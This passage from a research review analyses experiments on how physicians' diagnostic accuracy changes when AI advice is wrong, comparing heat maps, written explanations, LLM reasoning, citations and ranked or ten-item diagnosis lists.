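The benefit of the combination remained significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons, but some of the other effects did not. The figure for misleading text, 10.1 points, is probably the least reliable. Wrong advice usually came with a poorly rated explanation, so few of the 24 images with wrong advice can have had a highly rated one, and a handful of X-rays may account for the result.

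The labels are also uncertain. The three radiologists' pairwise kappas were between 0.45 and 0.50, close to those of the Michigan chart reviewers for pneumonia and heart failure. But the team excluded any image that one radiologist labeled "definitely present" and another "not present".

### Why written explanations increased agreement

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. Since overall accuracy hardly differed, the extra agreement must have helped on right advice about as much as it hurt on wrong advice. That is enough for a rough estimate of both effects:

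0.7 × gain on right advice + 0.3 × loss on wrong advice = 3.5 points

0.7 × gain on right advice = 0.3 × loss on wrong advice

The solution is a gain of 2.5 points and a loss of 5.8 points, close to the published differences on wrong advice. On images with wrong advice, text alone was 7.3 and 6.2 points worse than the two conditions with heat maps. For the average of its differences from the other three conditions to be 5.8, it must also have been about 4 points worse than advice without an explanation. The 4-point estimate is fragile, because a one-point difference in overall accuracy would move it by five points.

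If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same two effects would raise accuracy by 1.7 points (0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 5.8). A company that added written explanations to such a product could therefore truthfully report better average accuracy, even though its customers would catch fewer of the product's mistakes.

How the model wrote its explanations probably contributed. It first chose a finding and then generated text to support it, so when the finding was wrong, the text argued for the wrong disease in phrases learned from real radiologists. Heat maps come from the classifier itself and may highlight an irrelevant area. Participants who rightly rejected the AI's advice found less correct heat maps more useful, but there was no such pattern for text explanations.

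Participants still liked the written explanations best. On average they ranked heat maps last, below no explanation, and they judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier. Their low opinion of the heat maps may have protected them by making them more sceptical. A hospital that chose an explanation based on staff preference would have chosen text alone, which was the worst of the four options when the advice was wrong.

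### Boxes and arrows that look right either way

In an experiment from April to September 2022, a larger group of 132 radiologists and 88 internists and emergency physicians read the same eight X-rays as in the 2021 CHEST-AI experiment. For each physician, the researchers randomly chose two of the eight to come with wrong advice from ChestAId, a fictional AI.

Some physicians saw a box around the area of the X-ray that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. This is a local explanation, which concerns the individual image. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar. This is a global explanation, which describes how the AI works in general.

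| Diagnostic accuracy | Box | Typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Correct-versus-wrong gap | 69 points | 59 points |

Boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right. They made no significant difference when it was wrong (P = 0.39), but only 429 answers came after wrong advice. A simple calculation that treats those answers as independent gives a range for the effect of boxes, from lowering accuracy by 11 percentage points to raising it by 6.

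Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, even when the advice was wrong. They spent about 20 seconds on wrong advice with a box and 24 seconds on wrong advice with a typical X-ray. The researchers interpret this as "reliance without verification".

The boxes gave physicians little help in checking the advice. Radiologists drew them by hand to imitate a good AI and made them tighter when ChestAId showed high confidence. But that confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so advice with a tighter box was no more likely to be right.

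Two of the eight X-rays involve diagnoses that are hard to tell apart in acute respiratory failure. When ChestAId labelled a case of pulmonary oedema as pneumonia, only 10 of 54 physicians gave the correct diagnosis. When it labelled a case of pneumonia as pulmonary venous congestion (blood backing up in the lungs, usually from heart failure), 24 of 45 were correct. These are too few images to support a general rule, but they show how much the effect of wrong advice can vary between cases.

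The experiment also helps show how often physicians who reject wrong advice find the right diagnosis, which the 2021 scoring did not measure. In 2021, physicians rejected between 38% and 50% of the wrong advice. The ChestAId physicians had to name the correct diagnosis and did so only 25% of the time. Different physicians and the added explanations could account for some of the difference, but probably many physicians who reject a wrong diagnosis replace it with another wrong one. Opening the X-ray before the advice appeared was evidently not enough to protect the ChestAId physicians, although they didn't have to commit to a diagnosis at that stage.

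### Why an experiment with only correct advice can't settle the question

The 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues could be cited as evidence that explanations help. All 223 physicians read the same set of X-rays, and half of the physicians also saw arrows pointing to the area that had led to the diagnosis. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internists and emergency physicians (P = 0.042). Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

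All the advice was correct, and the team counted an answer as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice, so "accuracy" in this experiment is the rate of agreement. Arrows could raise that rate by helping physicians see the disease or by making them accept whatever they were told. Only wrong advice can separate these two explanations, because agreement with it would fall or stay the same if the arrows helped physicians see the disease, but rise if the arrows made them more accepting.

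In ChestAId, boxes, which are much like arrows, helped when the advice was right but showed no sign of helping when it was wrong, so the result does not support the more hopeful reading. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out wrong advice, partly because an obvious mistake among only eight cases might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser altogether. They expected that their participants would also have failed to reject wrong advice, and called for research on explanations that accompany it.

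Citations raise the same problem for written advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions alone, then with help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% when it did not. Those whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a citation and 92% when it did not.

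The gap between physicians' acceptance of right and wrong advice was 26 points without a citation (34 − 8) and 12 points with one (77 − 65). On these figures, citations made physicians worse at telling good advice from bad, although physicians also accepted more of the good advice. Advice with a citation may have differed in other ways, such as by sounding more specific, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

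### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

A language model can also explain its reasoning, which gives a physician more to check than a box or a citation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from CT or MRI scans and a short description, typing each diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The advice came from GPT-4, which was already an old model when the trial appeared.

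The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. The errors in the output were GPT-4's own and differed between formats.

| Output | Cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong one |
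|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 63% to 80% |

The ranges are there because the team reported separate figures for wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 above those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with hardly any explanation.

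The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a plain diagnosis must have come mostly from the cases where the advice was right, through two benefits that don't make wrong advice safer. GPT-4 was right about one more case in 20 with it, and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the plain format.

The team also compared the formats using only cases where the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format, and found no significant effect of step-by-step reasoning. The reported percentages are consistent with eight such cases, and GPT-4 was probably right about all of them. Radiologists with the ranked list were 95.8% accurate on these cases, which would be very unlikely if GPT-4 had made even one mistake that most of the group followed. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about how step-by-step reasoning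 affects radiologists when the advice is wrong.

The result for the ranked list is more worrying. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one appeared lower down, yet radiologists still tended to choose the first. The researchers suggest that five named options make a list feel complete, so physicians stop looking for others. Some of the difference may arise because the wrong diagnoses at the top of the lists were more plausible than those in the other formats. The trial was too small to rule this out, with 23 to 30 radiologists per group and four to seven wrong cases per format.

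### Example images for comparison

Physicians can check an explanation more directly if it gives them something to compare with the patient's X-ray. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* tests this by showing four X-rays with physician-confirmed cases of the disease the AI suggests. If the AI says "pneumothorax" (air around a collapsed lung) and the patient's X-ray looks nothing like the four examples, the physician has a reason to reject the advice.

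The participants were 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians, including internists, emergency physicians, anaesthetists and surgeons. Each diagnosed 12 X-rays showing a mass or nodule, an enlarged heart, a pneumothorax or fluid around the lung, choosing from 14 possible answers. They had no AI for three of the X-rays, the AI's diagnosis alone for three, the diagnosis and an optional heat map for three, and the example images for three. The researchers selected cases so that the AI was right on two-thirds of them.

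| Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis alone | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and example images | 69% | 27% |

Unlike the other X-ray experiments in this section, this one has an unaided baseline. Physicians were about as accurate with the wrong advice as without it on the same cases. However, they got only 24% of these cases right unaided, so wrong advice had little room to lower their accuracy. Accuracy would not have changed if a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

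The experiment was also small. Each physician saw about one wrong-AI case in each condition, and the confidence intervals extend about 15 points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a ten-point loss like the one in the 2025 Michigan experiment, or a benefit from the example images. On the cases the AI got right, accuracy was five points higher with the example images than with the diagnosis alone, but this difference could be due to chance.

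The ChestAId experiment used a simpler version of the same idea, with one typical X-ray instead of four examples. Physicians could see that the patient's image did not match it, but their accuracy when the advice was wrong was still only 26%. The experiment had no group that saw no explanation, so it is unknown whether accuracy would have been even lower without one.

### Whether clinicians can read an explanation

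A misplaced heat map is a useful warning only if maps are usually in the right place when the AI is correct. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a study in which heat maps did worse than clinicians at marking the relevant parts of an image. A physician who often sees a correct diagnosis with a slightly misplaced map will learn to ignore misplaced maps, including those that accompany wrong diagnoses.

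*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports a German survey of 33 physicians and medical students. Participants saw X-ray diagnoses with eight kinds of explanation and with none. For each kind, they assessed one right diagnosis and one wrong one. Half of the participants trusted wrong diagnoses. Heat maps were associated with the most false answers and were rated least understandable, at 2.7 out of 5.

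Even with their favourite explanation, a box combined with a written report, participants gave false answers 32% of the time and partly false answers 20% of the time. These percentages probably cover the right and the wrong diagnosis together, because no whole number of people out of 33 makes 32%, but 21 out of 66 answers does, and 13 out of 66 makes 20%. If nearly all the false answers came from the wrong diagnosis, as seems likely, up to 21 of the 33 participants (64%) answered it falsely.

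People made mistakes with every kind of explanation, but the ranking of the explanations is much less certain. Each kind was paired with only one wrong diagnosis, so heat maps may have come last because their wrong diagnosis was the hardest to recognise. Kayser and colleagues rotated 24 images with wrong advice through every condition and found that heat maps did better than text alone on those images, so their result deserves more weight.

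Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their collaborators found that the benefits and risks of AI explanations in skin disease diagnosis varied with the user's expertise, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026). On a chest X-ray, an emergency physician can probably tell that a collarbone isn't relevant to pneumonia, but may not know whether a faint shadow behind the heart is relevant.

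### Whether clinicians check

Kayser and colleagues asked participants after every image how useful the explanation had been in deciding whether the AI was right, and promised double pay to the top fifth. Both steps encouraged participants to examine the explanations. Nobody asks physicians on a ward about each heat map, so they may examine explanations less closely, and the benefit of combining maps and text could be smaller in practice.

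Participants took 36 seconds per image without an explanation, 40 with a heat map and 43 with text or with both. They spent no more time on poor explanations than on good ones, which suggests that they did not regularly notice flaws and go back to the X-ray. However, participants who spotted a poor explanation may have rejected the advice at once.

In an example published by Wagner and Schlippe, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, but the report beneath it describes a small pneumothorax and never mentions atelectasis. Anyone who compared the two would see the disagreement without having to interpret the X-ray, but a reader who looked only at the diagnosis, or took the report's length as a sign of care, would miss it.

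Physicians may check AI advice more thoroughly if they study the case first. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners up to 90 seconds to review each patient's history, test results and imaging findings before showing them a conversational AI's diagnosis. The physicians then chose among three lung disease diagnoses, with the AI's reasoning shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although physicians trusted highlighted text most.

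Physicians were 97.5% accurate when the AI was reliable and 95.5% accurate when it made more mistakes. Each set of five cases with the less reliable AI must have included at least one wrong suggestion, so physicians followed at most about 23% of the wrong suggestions, even if all their errors occurred in those cases. The initial 90 seconds may have helped, but so may easy cases and a choice of only three answers. Accuracy this high also leaves almost no room for one format to do better than another.

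*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that methods that help people verify an AI's output are more promising than explanations. A survey by Fok and Weld, cited in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, similarly found that explanations rarely improved the joint performance of people and AI unless they helped the person verify the answer.

The principle is sensible, but the X-ray experiments have not yet shown that it works for wrong advice. The example images were the clearest attempt, but the cases were too hard and too few to test them. A better test would use X-rays that most physicians diagnose correctly on their own, so that wrong advice could lower their accuracy and example images could prevent the drop. It would add wrong advice at random and compare advice shown with example images to the same advice alone.

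## Written cases with an AI list that omits the diagnosis (Dokkyo, 2021)

Some diagnostic programs give physicians a list of possible diseases, which is wrong when it omits the disease the patient has. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, tested a ten-item list with 22 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. On eight cases where the list omitted the diagnosis, physicians who saw it were right 31% of the time, compared with 39% for physicians who read the same cases without it. The difference is 8 percentage points, but with so few physicians the true effect could be a large loss or even a small gain.

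### Sixteen histories taken by a computer

The lists came from AI Monshin. More than 1,400 Japanese medical facilities use the program, according to *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024). A patient in the waiting room describes their symptoms on a tablet and answers about 20 questions, which the software chooses based on earlier answers. The software then writes up the history and ranks ten possible diagnoses.

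Harada and colleagues made vignettes from 16 of these histories, all from patients admitted to a community hospital within 24 hours of an outpatient visit. The vignettes contained only the history and vital signs. The AI's list included the confirmed diagnosis in eight cases, at ranks from first to ninth, and omitted it in the other eight. Each group of eight had one case of pneumonia and one of heart failure. The AI missed heart failure that was hard to recognize in a 90-year-old woman with constipation, swollen feet and a poor appetite. It also missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old woman with a fever and a cough, which is more surprising.

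The participants were five interns (in their first two years after medical school), eight residents and nine attending physicians (who had finished their training). The researchers randomly assigned 11 physicians to see the lists and 11 to work without them. Everyone had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses. An answer counted as right if any of the three diagnoses was correct, so a physician could copy two suggestions from the list and still add an idea of their own.

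Both groups read the history that the computer had taken, so the trial measures only the effect of the AI's list of diagnoses. If the software had asked the wrong questions, accuracy would have fallen equally in both groups, and the comparison would not show that harm.

### Accuracy with and without the list

| Cases | No list | With list | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| List included the diagnosis | 72.7% (64 of 88) | 84.1% (74 of 88) | +11 |
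| List omitted the diagnosis | 38.6% (34 of 88) | 30.7% (27 of 88) | −8 |
| All 16 cases | 56.3% (99 of 176) | 57.4% (101 of 176) | +1 |

The counts for answers given without a list add up to 98, not 99. Based on the paper's pooled totals, the missing answer belongs in the first row, so the 8-point loss does not change.

None of the three differences is statistically significant (P = 0.34 for the wrong lists). For the wrong lists, a simple calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 22. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 20 points, but detecting an 8-point loss as reliably would have taken about 140 physicians. Eight wrong lists are also a small sample of the mistakes the software makes.

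The same results would give a loss of 26 points against the average baseline and a gap of 53 points between cases with correct and wrong lists, mostly because the wrong lists came with harder ones.

A later experiment with shorter lists makes it more likely that the loss was real. Yamamura, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–assisted Differential Diagnosis on Clinical Decision-making in Dermatology*, asked 23 junior dermatology residents to diagnose 30 published cases, first alone and then with three suggestions from ChatGPT-5. In the 13 cases where all three suggestions were wrong, median accuracy fell from 15.4% to 7.7%, or from two correct cases to one (P = 0.018). The residents always worked alone first, but seeing a case a second time should not by itself lower their accuracy.

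### How the list crowded out other ideas

In a second paper, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) counted how many of the physicians' diagnoses also appeared on the AI's list. The share was 70.2% among physicians who saw the list and 55.1% among those who did not. The researchers conclude that the list affected at least 15% of diagnoses. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it is exploratory.

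Physicians drew on the list more for their alternative diagnoses than for their leading one. Seeing the list raised the share of diagnoses that matched it by 10 percentage points for the first choice, 18 for the second and 19 for the third.

The counts for the eight wrong lists suggest how this lowered accuracy. In these cases, physicians could be correct only if they gave a diagnosis that was not on the list.

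| Eight cases with a wrong list | No list | With list |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses written down | 248 | 244 |
| Diagnoses on the AI's list | 99 | 137 |
| Diagnoses not on the AI's list | 149 | 107 |
| Correct answers | 34 | 27 |
| Correct answers per diagnosis not on the list | 23% | 25% |

Physicians who saw the list wrote about as many diagnoses as those who did not, but 28% fewer that were not on the list. These off-list diagnoses were right about as often as those of physicians without a list. On these figures, the list took up some of the physicians' three answer spaces but did not make their own ideas worse. The lost spaces are enough to account for the whole drop in accuracy.

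Physicians who saw the AI list gave a diagnosis that was on it in 84% of cases when the list included the correct diagnosis and 56% when it didn't. The researchers took this as a sign that physicians could tell to some extent when the list was wrong. But the gap was similar in the group that never saw the lists, at 71% and 40%. Seeing the list therefore raised the share of matching diagnoses by 13 points when the list was right and 16 points when it was wrong. On a more favourable reading, right lists replaced about 45% of the diagnoses that physicians would otherwise have written from outside the list, while wrong lists replaced about 27%. That difference could reflect some judgement, or simply that a list containing the true disease has more convincing entries.

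In a simulation, 13 Spanish family physicians showed a similar tendency to follow the AI's wrong suggestions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), physicians questioned a virtual patient by voice while an AI updated a list of diagnoses. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 57% of consultations when they could see it and 40% when it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant.

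### Experience and stated trust

The Dokkyo physicians also said whether they trusted the AI. When physicians weren't shown the AI's list, their diagnoses matched it about equally often in every trust subgroup, but the rates differed between subgroups when they were shown it.

| Share of diagnoses on the AI's list | No list | With list | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interns | 52.5% | 79.3% | 27 |
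| Residents | 54.6% | 69.9% | 15 |
| Attending physicians | 56.4% | 63.7% | 7 |
| Trusted the AI | 55.0% | 78.0% | 23 |
| Did not trust the AI | 55.2% | 60.8% | 6 |

The differences for attending physicians and for participants who did not trust the AI could be due to chance. The pattern is plausible, but the intern row is based on a comparison of three people with two, and only nine participants in the whole trial did not trust the AI.

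Reading order may explain part of the list's influence on interns. Most residents and attending physicians said they thought of their own diagnoses before checking the list, whereas most interns looked at the list soon after reading the case. If reading order does matter, a hospital could reduce the influence by showing interns the list later, though the trial did not test this.

Following the list more closely did not clearly hurt the interns. They were right in 48% of cases with the list and 38% without it, because half the lists included the correct diagnosis and the interns had the most to learn from them. The researchers counted a commission error when every diagnosis a physician wrote was wrong and came from the list. Interns made this error in 25% of cases, residents in 13% and attending physicians in 9%. The paper gives no matching count for physicians without a list, who would also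 have written some of those wrong diagnoses.

Physicians who said they trusted the AI made commission errors in 20% of cases, compared with 9% for the others. After the researchers adjusted for sex and experience, the two groups had almost identical odds of making these errors (odds ratio 1.03), so stated trust may mostly have been a sign of inexperience. Attitudes to AI also predicted behaviour poorly in Nagendran and colleagues' sepsis experiment.

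### Asking physicians to judge the list

Physicians could set aside an AI's list if they could tell that it lacked the correct diagnosis. In 2023, Sakamoto and colleagues tested whether prompting physicians to consider this possibility would help. They gave 20 current and former physicians of the same Dokkyo department 20 new cases, with three minutes for each. Everyone saw the AI's list, which included the correct diagnosis in ten cases. Half of the physicians also had to state in each case whether they believed the list included it. The researchers call this trust calibration, meaning that users adjust their trust in the AI to its actual reliability.

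Accuracy was 41.5% among physicians who answered the question and 46% among those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.27). The confidence interval for the effect of answering runs from a gain of about 4 points in accuracy to a loss of about 13. The trial was small, but its results make the 15-point improvement the researchers hoped for very unlikely.

The physicians' judgements show why the question did so little.

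| Physician's judgement | List included the diagnosis | List omitted the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "It is not on the list" | 13 | 36 |

The physicians believed the list in 151 of 200 judgements and recognised only 36 of the 100 omissions. They were usually right when they rejected a list (36 of 49 judgements), but they rarely rejected one. Answering the question may even have made them more trusting. When asked afterwards how accurate they expected the lists to be, physicians who had answered it said 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, though this difference was not significant either.

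Physicians diagnosed the patient correctly 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that better calibration might improve diagnosis. But the causation could easily run the other way, because a physician who has recognised appendicitis only has to look for "appendicitis" on the list. Correct judgements were also concentrated in the cases where the AI was right, which were probably easier.

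The physicians had only the case itself to base their judgement on. The researchers had not told them how often the lists were right, and no warning appeared when they trusted the AI too much, although the drone simulation that inspired the study had used such warnings. Sakamoto and colleagues plan to add both the accuracy information and the warnings. They also suggest asking a more specific question, such as which findings do not fit the suggested diagnoses.

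### Errors the software made itself

AI Monshin made the mistakes in the Dokkyo lists itself, whereas the errors in the CHEST-AI experiment and the 2023 Michigan trial were planted. The researchers still chose which mistakes to include and made half the lists wrong. That proportion is realistic for patients who need admission, since the list omitted the final diagnosis for 55% of the 381 hospital patients from whom Sakamoto and colleagues drew their cases.

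These mistakes could do less harm than planted ones because they occurred in hard cases. When physicians diagnosed these cases without a list, 40% of the diagnoses they wrote were among the AI's wrong suggestions, so the list would often have confirmed an error they were going to make anyway.

In practice, physicians can also examine the patient and order tests. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 146 patients whose physicians had used AI Monshin at an outpatient visit within the two weeks before an unplanned admission. Physicians made diagnostic errors in 15.9% of cases when AI Monshin's list omitted the final diagnosis and 7.2% when it included it (P = 0.18). The physician's wrong diagnosis was on the list in only 4 of the 16 errors. In one of those four, the physician diagnosed heart failure, the tenth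 item on the list, in a 77-year-old woman with palpitations who had a clot in the lung. The review had no comparison group of patients seen without the software, so it cannot show whether the list caused any of these errors.

Agreement with an AI's list is weak evidence that the list influenced the physician. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, reports that clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of 102,059 virtual visits. But at Dokkyo, more than half of the diagnoses made by physicians who had not seen the AI's list were on it.

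Overall error rates can also hide an effect. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues tested Isabel Pro, a program that lists possible diagnoses, in four Swiss emergency departments. Swissinfo reports that 18% of the roughly 1,200 patients had problems with the quality of their diagnosis, whether or not physicians had used the program. The lists may have had no influence, or the effects of good and bad lists may have cancelled out, as they nearly did at Dokkyo.

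### A list compared with one answer

To follow a single wrong answer, a physician has to accept a false claim. A ten-item list is weaker advice because most of its entries are wrong even when it includes the right one, and physicians know they have to reject most of them. A list that omits pneumonia also doesn't rule it out.

The results with physicians fit this idea only loosely. The Dokkyo physicians lost 7 of 34 correct answers (21%) with the wrong lists. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians who were right on their own gave up their answer 35% of the time when a language model gave a wrong one. However, the Dokkyo figure is a net difference between two groups, and its physicians had three chances to be right. Spitzer and colleagues found the opposite pattern: radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis far more often when it headed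 a ranked list of five.

The most direct comparison comes from a study of people without medical training. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 599 people to choose which of 1,000 labels described a picture. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's best guess, and some saw its ten best guesses. The table covers two groups of heavily distorted pictures, on which the AI's best guess was almost always wrong.

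| Accuracy | Ten guesses included the answer for 60% of pictures | Ten guesses included the answer for 20% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24% | 52% |
| Best guess | 17% | 41% |
| Ten best guesses | 36% | 30% |

The longer list helped when it often included the answer, but when it usually did not, it lowered accuracy by 22 points, twice as much as a single guess did. People who saw one guess were more likely to report searching for a better label themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list feels complete, which would explain this and why the Dokkyo physicians offered fewer ideas of their own.

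AI Monshin's list has ten items however uncertain the software is, so its length doesn't warn physicians when the AI is unsure. An alternative is a conformal prediction set, which grows longer when the AI is less certain, so that it includes the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people who saw such sets were 51% accurate on the pictures in the last column, almost the same as with no AI. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with these sets than with fixed-length lists in three tasks. But the sets for Zhang and colleagues' hardest pictures averaged 91 labels, too many to read in a two-minute case.

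## Emergency clinicians given AI support in trauma and pneumothorax cases

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians about two minutes to decide whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions when an AI summarised the case and recommended a treatment than when they had no AI, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. However, most had already answered by the time a recommendation appeared, so the experiment is a weak test of how wrong advice affects accuracy.

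The outcome was a treatment decision, although the paper calls it "diagnostic accuracy". A participant could correctly recognise that a child was bleeding and still be wrong about whether the child needed blood. The closest equivalent in the 2025 Michigan experiment is treatment accuracy, which wrong predictions lowered by 12 percentage points.

### Two decisions for each of twelve children

The participants were 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems. Twenty worked in surgery (16 of them residents), 10 in emergency medicine and 5 in critical care. All were physicians except one nurse practitioner. The team excluded one physician's decisions because the videos had not played properly, leaving 34 participants and 816 decisions.

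The twelve vignettes came from real patients at Children's National Hospital in Washington. In each, a voice reported how the injury happened, then the vital signs and examination findings, as a paramedic and a bedside examiner would. The report lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had another 30 seconds to finish their answers.

To find difficult cases, the researchers used statistical models to estimate each patient's chance of receiving blood and of having brain surgery. They chose patients for whom at least one estimate was in or near the middle range, and they call these decisions borderline. For blood, the right answer was the one that a surgeon and an emergency physician had each reached independently after reading the chart. For brain surgery, the right answer was whether the child had had an operation, so a participant who disagreed with the original surgeons was wrong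 by definition.

Each participant saw three vignettes without AI, three with an AI summary, and six with a summary followed by a recommendation on each treatment. The AI was simulated, and nine of its twelve recommendations were right. The three wrong ones all concerned borderline decisions, where a real system would be most likely to fail. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

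### What a summary without a recommendation tests

In the other experiments, the AI misled clinicians by offering a wrong conclusion. The summary-only vignettes test whether an AI can help without that risk, because a summary offers no conclusion and leaves the clinician to decide what the findings mean. The display filled in as the voice reported each finding. It showed the number and severity of the patient's abnormalities and used colour to mark changing vital signs. This design goes further than selective prediction, used in the 2025 Michigan experiment, which withholds only some of the AI's conclusions.

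Some evidence for the idea comes from outside medicine. In a nutrition experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues cite, Gajos and Mamykina found that people learned more from AI explanations without a recommendation than from no AI. People who received a recommendation after making their own decision learned no more than they did without AI.

The team put errors only in the recommendations, so the trial doesn't show how clinicians would handle a summary that misleads by leaving something out or stressing the wrong finding.

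### Accuracy and time in the three conditions

The overall accuracy figures come from Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, and the last two columns come from the paper.

| What clinicians saw | Decisions | Correct | Final answers given during the report | Final answers given after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 204 | 55.8% | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 204 | 56.3% | 55% | 65% |
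| Summary and recommendation | 408 | 64.4% | 64% | 68% |

Clinicians without AI answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, little better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The summary alone made almost no difference. After adjustment for case difficulty and type of clinician, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high with the summary as without AI (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98, P = 0.33). Relative to the 55.8% baseline, that interval runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16, so the trial could easily have missed a useful benefit.

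Adding recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision to 1.80 times those without AI (P = 0.01). The difference between the two AI conditions was not significant (P = 0.15). If clinicians had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 75% of the time, about ten percentage points above their actual accuracy.

Neither kind of AI support changed how long clinicians took to reach a first answer or a final one. The team did not compare times for right and wrong recommendations. In about half of all decisions, clinicians gave their first answer after hearing the vital signs but before hearing any examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their answers.

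### How little the recommendations changed

The recommendations appeared only after the voice finished, and in a third of cases the participant had already moved on to the next patient.

| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 306 | 102 |
| Participant moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Participant saw it | 203 | 71 |
| Final answer correct, among those who saw it | 132 (65%) | 36 (51%) |

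Among clinicians who saw a recommendation, accuracy was 14 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, but case difficulty could explain the whole gap. Wrong recommendations came only with borderline decisions, whereas about half of the right ones came with clearer decisions. The team estimated that the odds of a correct answer were almost six times as high on the clearer decisions. Unaided accuracy of about 41% on borderline decisions and 80% on clearer ones would fit both that ratio and the overall 55.8%. At those rates, difficulty alone would create a gap of about 20 points. The team's test, which adjusted for difficulty, found no effect of whether the recommendation was right (P = 0.47). But it included decisions by people who had moved on before seeing the recommendation, which would partly hide any real effect.

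The paper does not report unaided accuracy for the decisions that came with wrong recommendations, so how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy on them is unknown. In 31 cases, participants had chosen the right answer before they saw a wrong recommendation, and they abandoned it in only 2 (6%). With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as about one in five.

Correct recommendations also had a limited effect. In 66 cases, participants chose a wrong answer before seeing a correct recommendation, and they switched to the right answer in 15 of them (23%). Showing advice after clinicians have chosen an answer may protect them from an AI's mistakes, but they also lose much of the benefit when the AI is right.

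The recommendations probably did not produce the whole 8.6-point improvement over no AI. Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 16 times after a recommendation appeared, including once after a wrong recommendation. Even if the recommendations caused all 16 corrections, they would account for only 3.9 points. The two AI displays also gave the same information until the voice stopped, but final answers given before then were 64% correct in the recommendation condition and 55% correct with the summary alone. The 64% excludes wrong answers that participants later corrected, which raises it by only about two points. Chance could have produced much of the remaining difference.

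### Time pressure and the order of advice

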